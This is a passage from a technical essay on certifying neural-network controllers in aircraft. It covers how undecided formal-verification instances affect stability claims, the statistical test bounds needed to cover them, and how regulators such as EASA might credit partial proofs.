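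Airbus's results show how much dropping undecided points can distort the stability rate. CROWN cannot report violations, so running it alone on the 2-epoch network and dropping the undecided points would have given a rate of 100 per cent instead of the true 55.8. Dropping points can also understate the rate. On the 500-epoch network, all 23 points left undecided after the attack and CROWN were stable, so dropping them would have given 54.1 per cent instead of 55.2.

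The range from 94.0 to 98.0 per cent describes only the 1,000 points. If they are a random sample of future operation, the applicant can apply the range to that operation by widening it to allow for sampling error. A cautious applicant counts the 40 undecided points as violations when calculating the lower limit and as stable when calculating the upper one. With the standard exact method for proportions, the 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 92.3 to 98.8 per cent. If all 40 had been found stable, it would have run from 96.9 to 98.8 per cent.

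A larger sample would not remove the uncertainty caused by undecided points. With 100,000 points and the same proportions of each verdict, the sampling error would almost disappear, but the interval would still run from about 93.9 to 98.1 per cent. This four-point gap would remain until someone resolved the undecided points.

The gap matters most when there is a pass mark. Suppose the applicant has to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of operating points are stable. The network passes easily if the undecided points are dropped, but if they are included, it needs at least 962 verified points out of 1,000. The engineers would then have to prove stability at 22 or more of the 40 undecided points.

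### How often an aircraft enters the undecided region

Counting boxes or properties takes no account of how often the system encounters each one. Let q be the probability that a demand falls in the undecided region, where a demand is one occasion on which the system uses the network. Let p be the probability that the network violates the property on such a demand. The region then contributes

q × p

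to the probability of a violation on any demand. Suppose that q is 0.001. With no other evidence p could be as high as 1, so the only available limit on the contribution is 0.001, or one in a thousand.

This limit does not depend on the number of boxes in the region. If the region is a single box out of 100,000, it accounts for 0.001 per cent of the boxes but 0.1 per cent of the demands, so the count understates its importance by a factor of 100. The count can also overstate a region's importance, since thousands of undecided boxes may describe encounters that almost never happen.

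An applicant can reduce the undecided fraction without proving anything new by splitting proved properties into smaller ones. If one of ten properties is undecided, the undecided fraction is 10 per cent. Splitting one of the proved properties into 1,000 smaller ones reduces it to about 0.1 per cent.

Tests inside the undecided region can provide a much better limit. If the network fails with probability p on each test, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

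p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the limit on p is about 0.0001. Multiplying by q gives 0.0000001, or one in ten million per demand.

The same calculation shows how many tests the partial proof saves. Without any proofs, the applicant would need about 30 million failure-free tests drawn from the whole of operation to reach the same limit. On average, 30,000 of those tests would fall in the undecided region, so the proofs replace the other 29.97 million.

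### The assumptions behind one in ten million

The tests have to be independent and follow the distribution of real operation inside the region. Spreading them evenly over the box is not enough, because aircraft may gather in one corner of it. Independence is a particular problem with cameras. If the 30,000 tests are video frames from only 30 landings, neighbouring frames will be almost identical. Counting each landing as a single test raises the limit on p to about 9.5 per cent and the region's contribution to about one in ten thousand per demand, both nearly a thousand times higher than with 30,000 independent tests.

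The calculation also treats q as known. An applicant who estimates q from flight data needs an upper limit on it as well. If each of the two limits has 95 per cent confidence, their product is only guaranteed to have 90 per cent confidence. If aircraft enter the region ten times as often as expected, the limit on the contribution is ten times as high.

Engineers must be able to recognise every failure, and the tested network must be the one installed on the aircraft. The proofs outside the undecided region must also apply to the onboard program, including its rounding. Otherwise, operation outside that region will also contribute failures.

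Nobody may discard a failed test, because removing it as "unrepresentative" and reporting a clean record would invalidate the calculation. A single failure in 30,000 tests would raise the limit only to about 1.6 in ten million, so the application might still succeed.

A limit per demand can also look stricter than it is. A collision-avoidance system that issues an advisory every second has 3,600 demands an hour, so a limit of one violation in ten million demands allows an average of up to 0.00036 violations per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure in a billion working hours for a safety-critical function such as flight control. If every violation counted as such a failure, supporting that limit would require about 11 billion clean test runs inside the region. Treating each encounter as one demand would give fewer demands per hour, but each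 test would then have to simulate a complete encounter.

When several regions are undecided, engineers should plan the tests for all of them together. Suppose ten regions each have a probability of 0.0001. If the engineers run 3,000 tests in each and add up the ten limits, the total is one in a million. If they instead draw all 30,000 tests from the combined region, in proportion to real operation, the limit is one in ten million, with the full 95 per cent confidence.

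### Can a statistical model reduce the number of tests?

Levy and Perl propose a statistical method called RoMA as evidence for regulators. It changes an input at random many times, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores. The fitted curve gives the probability that a wrong answer's score will exceed a chosen threshold. In an earlier study on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's results differed from an exact count by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. On slightly larger benchmarks, the exact count timed out after 24 hours.

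RoMA can therefore produce an estimate where exact methods time out, but its published accuracy may be too low for an undecided region. If "1 per cent" means one percentage point, the error is 100 times the example's limit of 0.0001. RoMA also estimates rare failures from a curve fitted mostly to ordinary samples, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. Counting failures requires many more tests but no assumption about the shape of the curve.

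The choice of formula matters even without such a curve. gRoMA, an extension of RoMA, averages results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. For 30,000 tests without a failure, the inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent, roughly 70 times the one above. It is valid for averages of any scores between 0 and 1, but the limit it gives is looser than necessary when no test fails.

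EASA's guidance can accommodate evidence of this kind. Under Objective LM-04, applicants should provide measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform in operation than in development. EASA notes that limits derived from the size and structure of a large network are often too loose to be useful, and that applicants with a large test set can obtain limits from testing instead.

### What to do with an undecided instance

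Engineers have six main ways to deal with an undecided instance, and some of them change what the applicant can claim:

| Measure | Best possible result | Effect on the original claim | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Proof or counterexample | None | One instance |
| Splitting | Proofs for all the pieces | None if every piece has a proof | The unproved pieces |
| Second method | Proof or counterexample | None | One instance, plus qualification of the second tool |
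| Testing | Counterexample, or a limit on the failure rate | A statistical claim replaces the proof | The tests, after any change to the network |
| Narrower operating domain | No undecided region left in the domain | A claim about fewer conditions replaces it | Safety assessment and operating limits |
| Retraining | A network that is easier to verify | The claim now concerns a new network | Every proof and test |

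A longer run is worth trying after a timeout, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it will settle few instances. The engineers should set the extra time in advance so that one hard instance does not delay the project indefinitely.

Splitting a region helps even if engineers can prove only some of the pieces. Suppose they halve the range of each of the five inputs in the region with q = 0.001, which gives 32 pieces, and prove 30 of them. If all the pieces are equally likely in operation, q falls to a sixteenth of its former value. The applicant then needs about 1,900 failure-free tests, instead of 30,000, for the same limit of one in ten million.

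A second verifier may succeed where the first did not because it computes different bounds or chooses different splits. Proofs from two tools can cover different parts of the same region, as long as both tools are sound and analysed the same network and property. The applicant must justify relying on both tools, and the missing proofs may not be worth the effort. If a single box out of 300,000 is undecided, testing or excluding it may take less work than qualifying another verifier.

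It is worth searching for counterexamples before taking any of the resource-intensive measures, as Airbus did. A counterexample proves that the instance is violated, so longer runs on it are pointless.

Narrowing the operating domain is legitimate if the aircraft stays out of the undecided region or hands control to something else there, such as the fallback table for ACAS Xu. EASA asks applicants to reassess the ODD and confirm that their test data cover it, so a change late in the project would reopen that work. Handing over control also reduces availability. If the system makes one demand per second and q is 0.001, it will have to hand over for an average of 3.6 seconds in every flight hour. Those seconds may fall together, during the kind of encounter the operator bought the system to handle.

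Retraining means repeating the most work and may create new undecided regions. EASA warns that going back to an earlier stage of training may invalidate the test data, because the engineers have already used the results to change the network. They would then need a new, independent test set.

### Rerunning the tool and changing the property

Earlier timeouts do not weaken a proof from a sound verifier, even if 99 attempts timed out before one returned "verified". A sound verifier never returns "verified" for a false property, no matter how many times it is run. Repeating an experiment until it gives the desired answer is misleading because each run could give that answer by chance.

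Statistical tests become weaker evidence when engineers test several networks and report only the one that passes. A network whose failure rate inside the region is 0.0001 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests. If engineers train 14 networks that are all this unreliable and test each one, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will pass. One correction is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the 14 attempts, which requires each network to pass about 56,000 tests instead of 30,000.

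The argument for rerunning a verifier depends on the tool being sound. An applicant who had run all the 2025 competition's tools on SoundnessBench and kept any "verified" verdict would have collected at least 18 false proofs. The record should therefore include every run. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, someone has to investigate before the applicant claims anything.

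Unlike rerunning the verifier, dropping an undecided property changes the claim. Suppose the safety requirements lead to 100 properties, and the verifier proves 90 and leaves ten undecided. If the applicant drops those ten, "All 90 listed properties are verified" would be true, but the requirements behind the dropped properties would still apply to the aircraft.

Weakening a property has a similar effect. In the two-neuron example, α-CROWN could not prove f ≤ 0.1 but did prove f ≤ 0.25. An engineer could replace the first property with the second and report a valid proof. But if the aircraft's safety depends on f ≤ 0.1, a proof that f ≤ 0.25 does not satisfy the requirement.

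An applicant should be free to correct a requirement that is wrong. For example, structural engineers might discover that a part tolerates more stress than they had assumed. A good check is whether the applicant would have made the same change if the verifier had proved the original property. The new limit should apply to all the affected instances, not only the undecided ones, and the record should keep the original property and its verdict.

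This is easier to enforce if the limits are set before the results are known. EASA expects applicants to define acceptable levels of stability in their planning documents (LM-02) and to control later changes (CM-01). Levy and Perl would have a competent authority, not the developer, set the acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs. Using the same probability and domain in any later test would remove much of the temptation to adjust the limit, although the authority would need enough technical knowledge to choose a sensible one.

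### All-or-nothing or partial credit

A property that covers every input favours all-or-nothing credit, because it is either proved or not. Under DO-178C, an applicant should also satisfy every objective for the software's level. The draft of ED-324 treats the finished product similarly. The slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

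There are also practical reasons for strictness. Undecided regions can be concentrated where the network matters most, as they were for ACAS Xu. An authority can check a complete list of proofs more easily than an estimate of how often aircraft will encounter certain conditions. Partial credit might also encourage applicants to add easy properties to make the undecided fraction look small.

But all-or-nothing credit should not extend from the objective to the evidence. LM-12 accepts verification cases, so an applicant could try to satisfy it with tests alone, which prove nothing about the inputs between them. Another applicant might run the same tests and also prove the property for 99.9 per cent of the region. The second applicant should not get less credit than the first because a verifier timed out on the rest. Penalising the timeout would discourage applicants from running verifiers or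 from disclosing that they had.

The ED-324 slides also state that a network can be qualified "with or without Open Problem Reports", which are records of known problems that remain when the product enters service. An applicant might be able to record an undecided region in such a report and explain its possible effects. However, the report does not remove the need for the missing evidence, and an authority could reasonably refuse one for a region where a failure would have severe consequences.

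The most defensible position is probably to allow partial credit for evidence but not for objectives. An applicant could claim proofs for most of the operational design domain, tests for one undecided region and an operating restriction for another, but together these would have to satisfy the whole objective. Any region without a proof, adequate tests or a restriction would leave the objective unsatisfied, however small the region. The undecided fraction would therefore determine how much other evidence the applicant needed.

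How far tests can make up for an undecided region depends on the consequences of failure. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software levels, so showing that the failure probability is below one in ten million per demand does not automatically satisfy any of its objectives. Test evidence may count for more under ED-324, because the slides describe its approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. Its first version will go no higher than level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse machine learning in items at levels A and B. For now, the argument over partial credit mainly concerns functions whose failure would not be catastrophic. At levels A and B, an applicant would probably have to prove the property for the undecided region or keep the network from controlling the aircraft there.
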